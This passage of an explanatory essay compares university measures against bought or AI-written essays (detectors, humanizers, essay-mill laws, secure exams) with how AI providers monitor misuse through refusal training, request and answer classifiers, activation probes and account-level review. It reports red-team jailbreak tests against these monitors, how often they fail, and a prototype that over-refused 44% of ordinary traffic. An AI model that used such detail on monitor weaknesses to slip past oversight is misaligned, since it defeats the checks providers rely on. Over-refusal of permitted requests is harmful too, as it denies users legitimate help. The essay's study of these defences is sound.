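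In other tests, the best detectors also rarely made mistakes on unedited text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) gave Pangram and GPTZero 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, and both classified all 400 correctly. With a sample of only 200 human texts, the true rate of human writing wrongly flagged as AI could still be up to about 1.5%. Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 older passages by well-known writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught at least 99% of AI text written from a short, plain instruction.

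The detectors did worse when Epoch AI gave the model five passages by an author and asked for something in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing, the figures were 25%, 24% and 29%. Any student could give a model their old essays to imitate in the same way.

Humanizers can have a much larger effect than StealthGPT had on Pangram. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) collected 642 abstracts of academic papers, half of them from before modern language models. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash produce three versions of each, two by rewriting the abstract and one by writing a new abstract from the article. They then ran everything through the humanizer Undetectable AI.

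| | Original abstracts flagged | AI versions missed | AI versions missed after humanizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, 2013–15 | 0% | 19% | 98.5% |
| GPTZero, 2013–15 | 0% | 44% | 96% |
| Pangram, 2023–25 | 15% | 14% | 97% |
| GPTZero, 2023–25 | 9% | 38% | 96% |

Before humanizing, many of the abstracts that the detectors missed were ones the model had only rewritten. Pangram missed about 3% of the new abstracts the model wrote, and GPTZero missed about 15%. After humanizing, both detectors missed nearly everything.

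Pangram therefore missed at most 5% of humanized text in any category of one test and nearly all of it in the other. The tests differed in the humanizer, the version of Pangram and the kind of text. It isn't clear which difference mattered most, though the humanizer is the most likely. Whatever the cause, a detector that works against one humanizer may fail completely against another, and a university can't learn from the vendor's test results which humanizer its students will use.

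Rewording AI text doesn't always hide it. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a small language model reworded ChatGPT's answers lightly and then heavily. Light rewording left the text as detectable as before or slightly easier to detect, apparently because the second model added its own patterns to those of the first. Heavy rewording lowered one classifier's detection rate from 99.5% to 67.5%. The classifier's scores for the reworded text mostly moved towards the middle of the scale, not to the clearly human end, so a lower threshold would have caught more of it but also wrongly flagged more human writing.

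### Training detectors on humanized text

Developers have responded by trying to detect humanized text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) tested two versions of Pangram, including one that its developers had trained to recognise humanizer output. This training may explain why Pangram did so well against StealthGPT. But it requires samples, which a vendor can only collect from humanizers it knows about. Detectors of forged typing had the same weakness.

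The humanizer's developer can usually test against the detector, while the detector's developer may not know that a new humanizer exists. Access to the detector's scores makes evasion easier. Sadasivan and colleagues tested an OpenAI classifier that had caught all the AI passages at a 1% false positive rate. It still caught about 92% after one rewording, but only 80% when they made ten versions of each passage and kept the one with the lowest score. A pre-submission check gives the same advantage to someone rewording a copied essay.

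Anxious students can also pay someone to check their AI scores, a trade that Moorhouse and Jia (2026) describe in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*. Some of these customers must be honest writers who fear being falsely flagged. Like Grammarly, GPTZero now offers both AI detection and AI writing. It began as a detector, but Constantin reports that it can also write a full paper with citations.

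Humanizing can damage an essay. *Humanized but Still True?* checked rewritten texts against the originals for changes to numbers, dates, names and words in quotation marks. All 11 commercial humanizers in its October 2026 test changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most changes were to quoted words, which were often sample phrases rather than statements by real people. When only numbers and names were counted, 10 of the 11 tools still altered at least one detail in 20% or more of the documents. Public rankings of humanizers score evasion and general similarity of meaning, but not whether these details are preserved.

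Older paraphrasing tools left odd synonyms behind, and a humanizer may leave a wrong date or a quotation that doesn't match its source. A marker has to look up the sources to catch these errors, and honest students also misquote. An open humanizer kept at least 97% of the numbers and names in a set of government texts, but it reworded most of the quotations despite instructions not to. Humanizers can therefore avoid some of these errors, and a customer who pays a person to humanize a draft may avoid more.

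### False accusations

A student accused of using AI is shown a score rather than a matching source. Goldbach points out that a detector can't explain why it flagged a text, and warns that universities may lose in court when they rely on the score. Fortune (2025) reports that students at one American university worried they would have no way to prove their innocence, while teachers had become more hesitant to raise violations because they didn't want to accuse anyone unfairly.

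Error rates also depend on which results a university counts as a flag. Some detectors have a "mixed" label for text that appears to be written partly by a person and partly by an AI model. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on admissions essays from before ChatGPT, so any flag was almost certainly false. Both had very low false positive rates for the label "AI". But GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" results and less confident ones.

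Students submit many essays, so a detector has many chances to flag an honest student. With a false positive rate of 0.5% and thirty assignments in a degree, 14% of honest students would be falsely flagged at least once if the errors were independent. With a rate of 0.1%, 3% would be. In practice the errors probably cluster, so fewer students would be flagged, but some would be flagged repeatedly because of how they write.

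Those students may be disproportionately people writing in a second language. The main evidence is a Stanford study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. Goldbach cites the study. Bowdoin College's *The Case Against AI Detectors* gives it as one reason for not supporting detectors, and Do (2026), in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, uses it to argue that universities should read the evidence before trusting a score. A plausible explanation, at least for detectors that use perplexity, is that people with a smaller English vocabulary choose common words more often, and language models give common words high probabilities.

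However, the Stanford study dates from 2023, and later detectors make far fewer mistakes on human writing in general. We shouldn't assume that a leading detector in 2026 still has a 61% chance of flagging honest work in a second language. But we can't assume that the bias has gone either, because Epoch AI tested the work of well-known writers, Jabarian and Imas used published texts and reviews, and Karr and colleagues did not study multilingual writers separately. A good test would be to run current detectors on essays that second-language students wrote before 2022, which universities have in large numbers.

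Second-language writers face another risk even when the detector is correct. Many use AI to correct or polish English they wrote themselves, which some universities allow. When Gemini rewrote abstracts without being given the articles, Pangram flagged 64% of the rewrites of older abstracts and 80% of the rewrites of recent ones. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Karr and colleagues call this light editing, but their instructions asked Gemini to rewrite the prose to sound more human, which goes well beyond fixing grammar. Still, if a detector correctly flagged a student's paper because AI had changed the wording, the university would be wrong to conclude that AI had done the student's thinking.

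Karr and colleagues also found that Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but only 2% of recent chemistry abstracts, and they warn that detectors may be biased against the humanities. But neither detector flagged any abstracts from 2013–15, in any subject, so theologians' writing style is unlikely to be the whole cause. Perhaps theologians now use AI for their abstracts more than chemists do. However, the detectors may have been trained on some of the older abstracts, which would make the absence of flags weaker evidence against bias.

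### Universities that have turned detectors off

Digital Journal's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026), an AFP report, describes a move away from AI detectors that began in 2023. Vanderbilt University disabled Turnitin's detector that August, after calculating that it could have wrongly labelled about 750 of the 75,000 papers students submitted in 2022. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), which collects universities' own statements, reports that Yale has also disabled Turnitin's detector and that the University of Wisconsin–Madison decided not to offer one.

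Washington State University cancelled its AI detector contract in February 2026. The detector had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, and the university estimated that almost 1,500 were falsely flagged. Like Vanderbilt's figure, this estimate assumes a 1% false positive rate rather than counting actual mistakes. At the rates Jabarian and Imas measured for the best detector, the number would be far smaller. The results of the university's hearings are harder to dismiss. From 2023 to 2025, its hearing boards cleared the student in a third of AI cases because they had no evidence except the detector's result. Some of those students may have used AI, but the university couldn't show it.

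South African universities have also grown more cautious about AI detectors. *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026) reports on nine of them. Some have stopped using detectors, one never started, and many say that a result can't be conclusive evidence of misconduct. But Moorhouse and Jia write that many institutions still treat AI scores as evidence, and that some have set a score above which disciplinary action may follow.

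### The case for keeping detectors

Much of the criticism concerns weak detectors or the use of a score as proof, and neither is a reason to ignore a good detector altogether. Even trained markers at Deakin wrongly flagged 13% of honest essays when looking for bought work, and people did little better than guessing on text that GPT-3 had reworded. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* found that frequent users are accurate at spotting AI text, but a university can't assume that all its markers have this skill. If a university turns its detector off, lecturers will still have suspicions, and their hunches may be less accurate than the detector and no fairer to second-language writers.

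Detection is also cheap. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram cost about two cents for each AI passage it caught. At that price, a university can screen every essay and question only the few students whose essays are flagged about their drafts and sources. Using a score to decide which essays to investigate requires much less confidence than using it to punish someone. Detectors may also discourage some students from submitting AI text, although none of these tests measured deterrence.

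The strongest objection to screening is that it will mostly catch students who are careless or can't pay for a good humanizer. Karr and colleagues go further and argue that students who honestly use AI to edit their work are now more likely to be punished than students who cheat by submitting AI-written essays they have run through a humanizer. Their figures support this for the tools they tested, if a university treats every flag as misconduct. A university that permits AI editing would have to look at a student's drafts before treating a flag as evidence of cheating.

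Humanizers weaken the evidence from an unflagged essay much more than the evidence from a flagged one. Suppose a detector flags 0.5% of honest essays, 98% of AI essays, and 3% of AI essays that students have humanized. A flag is still six times as likely for a humanized essay as for an honest one, so it remains a reason to investigate. But the detector leaves 97% of humanized essays and 99.5% of honest ones unflagged, so the lack of a flag does almost nothing to distinguish them. A university can reasonably ask a flagged student some questions, but it can't treat the unflagged essays as proof that the other students wrote their own.

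## Laws, penalties and changed assessments

An unflagged essay may still be someone else's work, so governments and universities also use measures that don't involve reading it. Laws against essay mills raise the supplier's risk, academic penalties raise the student's risk, and supervised assessments remove the chance to hand in bought work.

### Laws against selling essays

In England, the *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022* makes it an offence to provide a cheating service to a student in commercial circumstances, or to arrange for someone else to provide one. Advertising such a service is a separate offence. Burghart, a government minister, told universities in a letter that the law also protects sixth forms and other colleges. The punishment is a fine. Students who buy essays commit no offence under the Act, and neither do relatives who write them for free.

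Australia's 2020 law also targets sellers and advertisers, who face up to two years in prison and fines of up to A$110,000, according to TEQSA's *Material promoting cheating services displayed on campuses*. TEQSA can also ask a court for a civil penalty, and it doesn't have to prove which student received the work. New Zealand banned selling and advertising cheating services in 2011, and Ireland did the same in 2019.

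The Australian parliament chose to leave the punishment of students to their universities. This may make students more willing to give evidence against a seller. It also gives sellers less to threaten students with, which matters because some sellers blackmail their customers.

There seems to be no official count of prosecutions under the English law, so it is hard to say how much risk the law has created for essay mills. In March 2026, an Australian court penalised a seller for breaking that country's 2020 law. It was the first such penalty, more than five years after the law took effect.

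### The case against Chegg

The Australian case concerned Chegg, an American company that sells subscriptions to a "homework help" service. Subscribers could upload questions, and experts working for Chegg's Indian subsidiary posted answers that other subscribers could also see. The Federal Court of Australia's judgment, *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency v Chegg, Inc* (2026), describes three breaches involving students at Monash University in 2021 and 2022. On the day of an exam, one student uploaded screenshots of it and received answers. Another handed in an assignment that repeated the expert's errors.

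Chegg's honour code banned cheating, and the company trained its experts to look out for words such as "exam", "test" and "quiz". The experts still answered the three tasks, although one had "Assignment" in its title and the other two showed how many marks each question was worth. Chegg and TEQSA agreed that the company's procedures were either inadequate or not properly followed.

The court ordered Chegg to pay a penalty of A$500,000, less than a third of the maximum, and A$150,000 in costs. At about 70 US cents to the Australian dollar, the penalty was roughly 4% of Chegg's Australian revenue in 2022, or 16% of the much smaller figure for 2025. The judge thought the penalty was enough to deter Chegg and others.

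A seller's expected cost also depends on how likely a penalty is. This penalty was the first a court had imposed under the law in more than five years, and it came almost four years after the last breach. Monash had detected and reported the cheating, and Chegg had told the university which subscribers uploaded the questions and viewed the answers. An essay mill with anonymous owners would be unlikely to share that information.

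The judge also concluded that "work" in the law means the intellectual labour of doing an assessment, not just the finished answer. Chegg's experts were people, so the ruling doesn't settle whether an AI company has done such work when its model writes an essay.

### Sellers abroad and blocked websites

The Australian law applies to sellers "in Australia or elsewhere", according to the notice TEQSA displays in place of blocked websites. But a fine is hard to collect from a firm with no office or assets in Australia. Chegg was an easier target because it was a listed company with a reputation to protect and over 100,000 Australian subscribers. Draper, Lancaster and colleagues point out in *Essay mills and other contract cheating services* that very few places ban these services, so sellers can register and operate legally in most countries.

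TEQSA can have a website blocked without the seller's cooperation. It can ask the Federal Court to order internet providers to block the site, or use a faster procedure it has agreed with the telecoms industry. It first used the faster procedure in 2022 against 40 sites, which received about 450,000 visits a month in total from Australia, according to TEQSA. By the middle of 2025 it had blocked 475 sites and removed 1,020 advertisements from social media, according to its *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025). Academic Jobs (2026), a recruitment website, reports that TEQSA blocked over 80 more in November 2025, which would bring the total to more than 550.

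TEQSA has blocked many sites, but many remain accessible. When the 2022 blocks began, it had a list of more than 2,300 suspected cheating websites, 579 of them aimed specifically at Australian students, according to Information Age's *Australians blocked from cheating sites*. The totals count websites rather than firms. A firm that runs a dozen client sites loses only one when TEQSA blocks an address, and can cheaply register another.

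People who try to open a blocked site land on a TEQSA page that warns them about cheating services. The page had about 49,000 visits in 2024–25. Before they were blocked, the first 40 sites alone were getting visits at a rate of 5.4 million a year, over a hundred times as many. Either very few people were still trying to reach the blocked sites, or the redirection missed most of them. Those who stopped trying may have stopped buying essays, or they may have found another supplier.

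### Where the sellers went

Sellers have changed how they find customers. In April 2024, TEQSA told universities that traffic to cheating websites had fallen substantially and that more students were reporting direct approaches by email or in class groups on messaging apps. According to TEQSA's *Sector alert* (2026), sellers were by then approaching students on campus and reportedly blackmailing former customers into signing up others.

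*On his first day at Sydney Uni, Aaron joined a group chat* (Powers, 2026) describes one such approach. People in bright pink hats invited a new student to scan a code that would help him meet classmates and find tutors. The code led to a WeChat group with more than 400 members. Some of the "students" who befriended him there later deleted their selfies and began to advertise tutoring. The services on offer included leaked exam papers, for about $200 to $300 each, and hidden cameras.

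Blocking may not be the main cause of this apparent shift from websites to private messages. Sellers were already using social media and online marketplaces before the 2022 blocks, according to *TEQSA set on pro cheaters*. ChatGPT was released a few months after the blocks began, and TEQSA lists both blocking and AI as possible reasons for the shift.

Chegg's subscriber numbers offer a rough way to separate the effects of Australian enforcement from those of competition from AI. From 2022 to 2025, they fell by about 65% worldwide, from 8.1 million to 2.87 million, and by about 72% in Australia, from 117,216 to 33,140. If enforcement had been the main cause, we would expect a much steeper fall in Australia than elsewhere, since few other countries have such laws. Competition from AI seems a likelier explanation for most of the decline. Chegg is only one company, though, and essay mills may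 have fared differently.

Some evidence suggests that the law had an effect before ChatGPT. The minister responsible for education in early 2022 said that searches for cheating services had fallen by almost a quarter since TEQSA set up its integrity unit. But fewer searches don't necessarily mean fewer purchases, particularly if sellers were finding customers in other ways.

Sellers also use labels that make them look legitimate. TEQSA has found campus posters offering "assignment help", and the WeChat sellers called their service tutoring. These labels make enforcement harder, because TEQSA has to show what a tutor actually did. But it isn't clear that sellers adopted them because of the law. Years before England or Australia banned essay mills, the mills were telling customers to use the work they bought only for research.

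Even if every blocked seller moved elsewhere, the total trade might shrink. A website can reach thousands of students at almost no cost, while a recruiter on campus has to talk to them in person and risks being reported. But the remaining trade may be more dangerous for students, because a recruiter who knows their names and classmates has more to blackmail them with. It is also harder to study, because researchers can't see most private chats, whereas they could count public websites and read their order feeds.

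### What would deter a student?

Students' decisions depend partly on what they expect cheating to cost them. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in this way in 1968, and the same reasoning applies to buying an essay. A student who cares only about costs and benefits will buy if

V − C > p × L

where V is the value of the essay to the student (the time saved and any improvement in the mark), C is its price, p is the chance of being caught, and L is the cost of the penalty.

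Suppose an essay costs a student £100 and is worth £300 to them, a gain of £200. If the penalty is repeating the year, which might cost the student £20,000 in fees and lost earnings, buying the essay stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds 1%. If the penalty is failing one course, which might cost £2,000, the chance has to exceed 10%. Curtis estimates that universities catch fewer than 5% of students who submit someone else's work, so at that rate the lighter penalty would not deter this student.

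*Contract cheating & the market in essays* (Rigby, Burton and colleagues, 2015) measured how students respond to different risks and penalties. The researchers recruited 90 undergraduates at three UK universities who had a real essay due in two or three weeks. Each student chose eight times between buying one of three essays and writing their own. The essays varied in grade, in price (£25 to £100), in the chance of detection (1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100) and in the penalty (a mark of zero for the course or repeating the year).

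Half of the students chose to buy an essay at least once. Seven chose to buy every time, and the other buyers decided based on the offer. The students also chose between gambles for real money, and those who were more willing to take risks were more likely to buy essays.

Rigby and colleagues used these choices to estimate how much an essay was worth to the group of students open to buying one. The table shows the value of a first-class essay to a student in this group who expected a third, the lowest passing grade. The first figure is their own estimate, and the other three are calculated from their published coefficients.

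| Chance of detection | Zero for the course | Repeat the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £277 | about £193 |
| 1 in 100 | about £214 | about £40 |

The £40 estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Rigby and colleagues found no clear willingness to pay for any essay when the higher risk was combined with the harsher penalty. Raising only the risk or only the penalty reduced willingness to pay, but it remained comfortably high enough for a sale.

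The harsher penalty reduced the essay's value to students by about £84 at the lower risk of detection and £174 at the higher one. The higher risk was ten times the lower, so the reduction would also have been ten times as large if the students had multiplied chance by penalty, as in the formula. They don't seem to have done so, because it was only about twice as large. The estimates are imprecise, but the students probably treated a 1 in 1,000 chance of repeating a year as a bigger threat than the formula implies. If real buyers think the same way, a severe penalty can deter some of them even when universities catch very few.

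Choices like these are better evidence of what influences students than of how many would buy. Nobody had to pay for an essay or risk a penalty, so some students may have been too ready to say yes, while others may have been too cautious because academics were running the session on campus. Rigby and colleagues don't know which effect was larger. The essays in the experiment also came with a guaranteed grade, whereas real buyers may get a poor essay or nothing at all. None of those essays cost more than £100, so the £277 figure is an extrapolation.

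Real buyers also aren't shown the chance of detection alongside the price, so a university that catches more cheats will deter others only if students hear about it. Announcing a harsher penalty is easier, but Rigby and colleagues note that even a zero for the course was more severe than many universities' penalty for a first offence. Harsher penalties also do more harm to students punished by mistake, so a university can't safely use them to make up for a low detection rate when its evidence is as weak as a marker's suspicion or an AI detector's score.

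### Securing some assessments

Universities can instead reduce what a student gains by cheating. If a student has to show the same knowledge in a supervised exam, a bought essay helps less, and may even leave the student worse off for not having learned the material.

The University of Sydney has built its assessment system around this idea. *The Sydney Assessment Framework* divides all assessments into two "lanes", secure and open. Secure assessments take place in person under supervision, and examiners decide whether students may use AI. These assessments include exams, supervised class tests, observed work on placements, and "interactive orals", in which a student talks through a realistic scenario with an examiner. Open assessments include essays, reports, portfolios and dissertations, and lecturers can't ban or restrict AI in them.

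This last rule avoids a ban that nobody can enforce, which would mainly disadvantage the students who obey it. Sydney links the two lanes to two of TEQSA's principles. Open assessments should prepare students for a society full of AI, and secure ones should let the university make trustworthy judgements about what they have learned.

A task can also have a part in each lane. A student might prepare a presentation with AI and then answer questions about it in person. The examiner only needs to judge whether the student understands the slides, so nobody has to prove who wrote them. A student who can't answer gets a low mark without being accused of cheating.

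Other Australian universities are making similar changes. The University of New England split its assessments into secure and open tasks from early 2026. Curtin University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in January 2026 and advises staff not to prohibit AI in unsupervised tasks, because they can't reliably detect it. From January 2027, UNSW (2026) will require secure assessment of what each degree is meant to teach, and from 2028 it will plan assessment across whole degrees.

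TEQSA has encouraged this without imposing one model. In June 2024 it asked every registered higher education provider for a plan to deal with the risks AI poses to assessment, and all of them replied. Most of the reforms are too recent for anyone to have measured whether they reduce cheating or produce graduates who know more.

### Costs and objections

Sydney's students made over 2.2 million assessment submissions in 2024. They sat about 287,000 exams and tests during the semester, roughly 13% of that number. Securing every assessment would therefore require several times as much supervision, which the university acknowledges would be costly, inconvenient and intrusive. It plans to place secure assessments mainly at important milestones across a whole degree, instead of requiring each course to secure its own.

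Oral questioning takes even more staff time, because an invigilator can watch a room full of students but an examiner usually questions one at a time. A 15-minute conversation with each of 300 students takes 75 hours, not counting preparation or marking. Orals may also be unfair to students who are anxious or speak English as a second language. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith had the same worry about interviews with suspected cheats.

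If a degree has only a few secure assessments, a student could buy most of the other coursework and study hard for the secure assessments, and their final marks might still overstate what they know. How serious this is depends on how many marks the other coursework carries and whether students must pass the secure assessments. Exams also can't replace a dissertation, since they give students no time to research a question, change their minds and rewrite. Examiners can question a student about a finished dissertation to check that they understand it, but this doesn't show that the student could have written it.

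Students can cheat in supervised exams too. SBS News' *A tiny camera. A hidden earpiece* (2026) describes how a camera sends pictures of the questions to an accomplice outside the exam room, who reads the answers into the student's earpiece. According to Powers, the University of Sydney confirmed in June 2026 that exam materials in ten subjects had leaked. Someone had photographed the papers inside the exam room with button cameras, and the pictures appeared on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

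Exam cheating is still riskier for the student than buying an essay. It requires equipment and an accomplice who can answer quickly, and the student has to wear a camera in front of an invigilator. If the invigilator finds the camera, the university has physical evidence, which is much easier to defend at a hearing than a judgement about writing style. But the sellers' move into exams shows that the security of an exam depends on the security of the room, and universities may have to spend more on searches and checks as the devices get smaller.

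Tighter checks could be particularly hard on disabled students. Sydney wants supervisors to be able to restrict wearable devices, including earpieces and smart glasses, but some students need hearing aids or medical sensors. These students may have to disclose a condition and arrange an exception before each exam, and every exception gives supervisors another device to check. Timed exams can also disadvantage students who write slowly or whose symptoms vary from day to day.

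The University of Sydney offers academic adjustments and special consideration for such problems. In its framework, the university asks staff to design open assessments so that as few students as possible need adjustments, which is harder for an exam at a fixed time and place. A university that moves marks from coursework to exams should therefore expect more requests for adjustments and compare disabled students' results before and after the change.

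## How AI providers watch for misuse

AI providers can check what users ask and how the model answers. They can also limit who may use a model and what it can do, without reading anyone's requests. Universities similarly combine checks on submitted essays with supervised exams.

### From a request to an investigation

Suppose someone asks an AI model for help breaking into a company's network. The first safeguard is the model itself, which the developer has trained to refuse such requests. The provider's content monitor also uses a classifier to score the request. If the request gets past both, a second classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through. Days or weeks later, other software may examine everything the account has sent and refer the account to a human investigator.

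| Stage | What it covers | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusal | The conversation so far | The model declines |
| Request classifier | The request | The provider blocks it before the model answers |
| Answer classifier | The answer so far, sometimes with the request | The provider stops the answer |
| Account-level review | Stored activity from one or more accounts | The provider refers the account to an investigator |
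| Human investigator | Flagged conversations and related activity | The provider clears, restricts or bans the account |

OpenAI describes similar layers for its own models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that no single layer is perfect, but together they make a model very difficult to misuse. The difficulty depends partly on whether the layers miss the same cases.

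### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of its classifiers. The first, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), describes a method that begins with a "constitution", a written list of rules about what a model may and may not help with. The rules for chemical weapons allow the model to explain the properties of household chemicals, but not to help someone acquire or purify restricted ones. The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples might block most of chemistry.

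The researchers then had a language model without safety training write requests and answers in every category. They knew each example's category, so nobody had to label the examples by hand. Software produced more versions by translating and rewording the examples and by adding known tricks for getting past safeguards, and another model generated new tricks. The researchers also added harmless requests collected from contractors to teach the classifiers what ordinary use looks like.

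They trained two classifiers on this material. One scores the request. The other scores the answer after every word or part of a word by predicting whether the complete answer will be harmful. If that score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there.

Written rules make the classifiers fairly quick to update. A company that trains a detector on humanized essays has to find samples first, while an AI provider worried about a new danger can add a rule and generate its own examples. But the generated examples may not resemble what real users send.

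### What the first classifiers blocked

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering outsiders up to $15,000 to get past it. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Participants were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions on a subject. The test used ten such questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submitted method got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict to use in a real product.

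The researchers then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on 5,681 machine-generated attacks of kinds they had left out of its training. It blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

The two results are for different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the system that refused 44% of traffic, while the usable one was mainly tested with attacks written by software. The 0.38-point increase comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. When Sharma and colleagues used the same methods to cover all four types of weapon, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. A monitor that covers more subjects will usually block more harmless requests.

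The researchers also tested how much each layer contributed by running a sample of the paid testers' prompts through different combinations of safeguards. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer 16% of the time. That figure is low probably because the testers had often changed the questions' meaning to get them past the classifiers. Training the model to refuse reduced the rate to 14%, adding a request classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Against people who were trying hard, refusal training therefore prevented few harmful answers and the classifiers prevented most of them. Refusals probably matter much more when a user simply asks for something forbidden.

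### Cheap checks before expensive ones

The second account, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), describes two main changes. First, one classifier evaluates the request and the answer together, because some answers look harmless without the question. Second, a check that uses very little compute runs before the one that uses much more.

A probe is a check that takes almost no extra computation, because it uses numbers called activations that the model has already calculated while processing the text. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight it learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. In one example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over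 16 neighbouring tokens so that it wouldn't learn to flag a whole conversation because of one odd word.

Anthropic tried the system on real traffic in December 2025. Out of every million exchanges, the probe passed about 55,000 (5.5%) to a larger classifier for a second check, and the system flagged 500 (0.05%) for refusal. The probe can be oversensitive because most of its false alarms use only a little computing time and the user never notices them.

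The final score combines the probe's result with the classifier's. This works better than either alone, partly because they make different mistakes.

The table compares four versions. A serious weakness is a method that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
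| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The clearest improvement is in cost. If the first version adds about a quarter to the cost of running a model, as the 2025 system did, the last adds less than 1%. It is less clear that the final version wrongly refuses fewer requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare its rate of 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but their own version of the older design wrongly refused only 0.073%, and two of the other designs had lower rates than the final one.

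The last column involves small numbers. Even if the final system were no stronger than the first, testers would find one weakness or none in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The case for judging requests and answers together is stronger when we combine the three newer versions, in which testers found eight weaknesses in about 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first. Experts outside the paid programme still found universal jailbreaks for the third version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

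Other companies use similar designs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a first check that needed little computation discarded most candidates. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI's first check tests whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic such as biology, whereas Anthropic's tests for signs of a jailbreak. OpenAI has since added classifiers that use activations, starting with GPT-5.6.

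### What people can review

Even a very low rate of false alarms produces more flags than people can read. Suppose a provider handles 100 million requests a day and wrongly flags 0.05% of them, or 50,000. If each took five minutes to review, the provider would need about 520 people working eight-hour days to clear innocent requests.

Anthropic's 0.05% figure includes any real violations the system caught, so the system's false alarm rate can't be higher than that. But the system covers only a narrow group of weapons. Providers also check for fraud, hacking and other forbidden uses, and each of these checks adds more false alarms.

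If one request in a million breaks the rules and the monitor catches 95% of those, only about one flag in 530 would be correct. A provider can still block every flagged request automatically, because a wrongly blocked user loses one answer and can usually carry on. But it can't sensibly ban users on the same evidence, so it needs some way to choose the few cases that a person should read.

### Judging accounts instead of requests

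One way AI providers watch for misuse is account-level review, in which they judge many of a user's requests together instead of one at a time. Each request may look like ordinary research, but together they may reveal that "somebody is actually attempting a cyber attack", according to an explanation quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

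A classifier that misses most of an attacker's requests can still identify the attacker if the provider counts flags per account. Suppose that a classifier flags 5% of requests from someone planning an attack and 0.05% of innocent requests. If every account sends 200 requests in 30 days and the provider investigates any account with at least three flags, the attacker can expect about ten flags and has a more than 99% chance of being investigated. An innocent user has a chance of about one in 6,500. At 100 million requests a day, there would be 15 million accounts, and investigators would have to clear about 2,300 innocent ones a month, or 76 a day. If they investigated every flagged request instead, they would have to clear about 50,000 innocent requests a day.

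Chakraborty and colleagues described the same advantage for AI detectors, which can work with weak evidence if they have enough text from one source. The example is too optimistic, though, because it assumes that false alarms fall on users at random. A virologist or a security engineer may trigger the classifier every week by doing their job, and a rule that counts flags will single them out. Error rates have been published for the classifiers but seemingly not for account-level review, so outsiders can't tell how often it leads to a wrongful ban.

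Some misuse is spread over several accounts, which makes it harder to detect by looking at any one of them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes companies using thousands of fake accounts to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. A provider has to compare accounts to find this kind of misuse.

### Who keeps the conversations

A provider can't compare requests over time unless somebody stores them. Anthropic had agreed with many business customers to keep none of their conversations, but in June 2026 it began to require 30 days of storage for its most capable models. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one for reasons such as an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't change. Anthropic deletes the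 data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

Customers in regulated industries often found even this hard to accept, and Anthropic and OpenAI looked for alternatives. When OpenAI didn't keep a customer's data, its existing checks judged each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its new system looks for patterns across interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, without the requests or answers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explains that the data can stay on the customer's systems, or OpenAI can store it under encryption keys that the customer controls. The system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans. OpenAI still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse and reviews them manually, because the law requires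 it to report such material.

Anthropic's alternative also lets customers keep the data. Automated systems check a rolling window of activity and send any warnings to the customer, whose own staff investigate, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. This suits a bank with a dishonest employee or a stolen password, since the bank wants to stop the misuse and is allowed to read its own files. It would work much less well if the customer itself were behind the misuse, because the warning would go to the culprit. Until the system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the same models without storage, which somewhat reduces its ability to detect patterns in their use.

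### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

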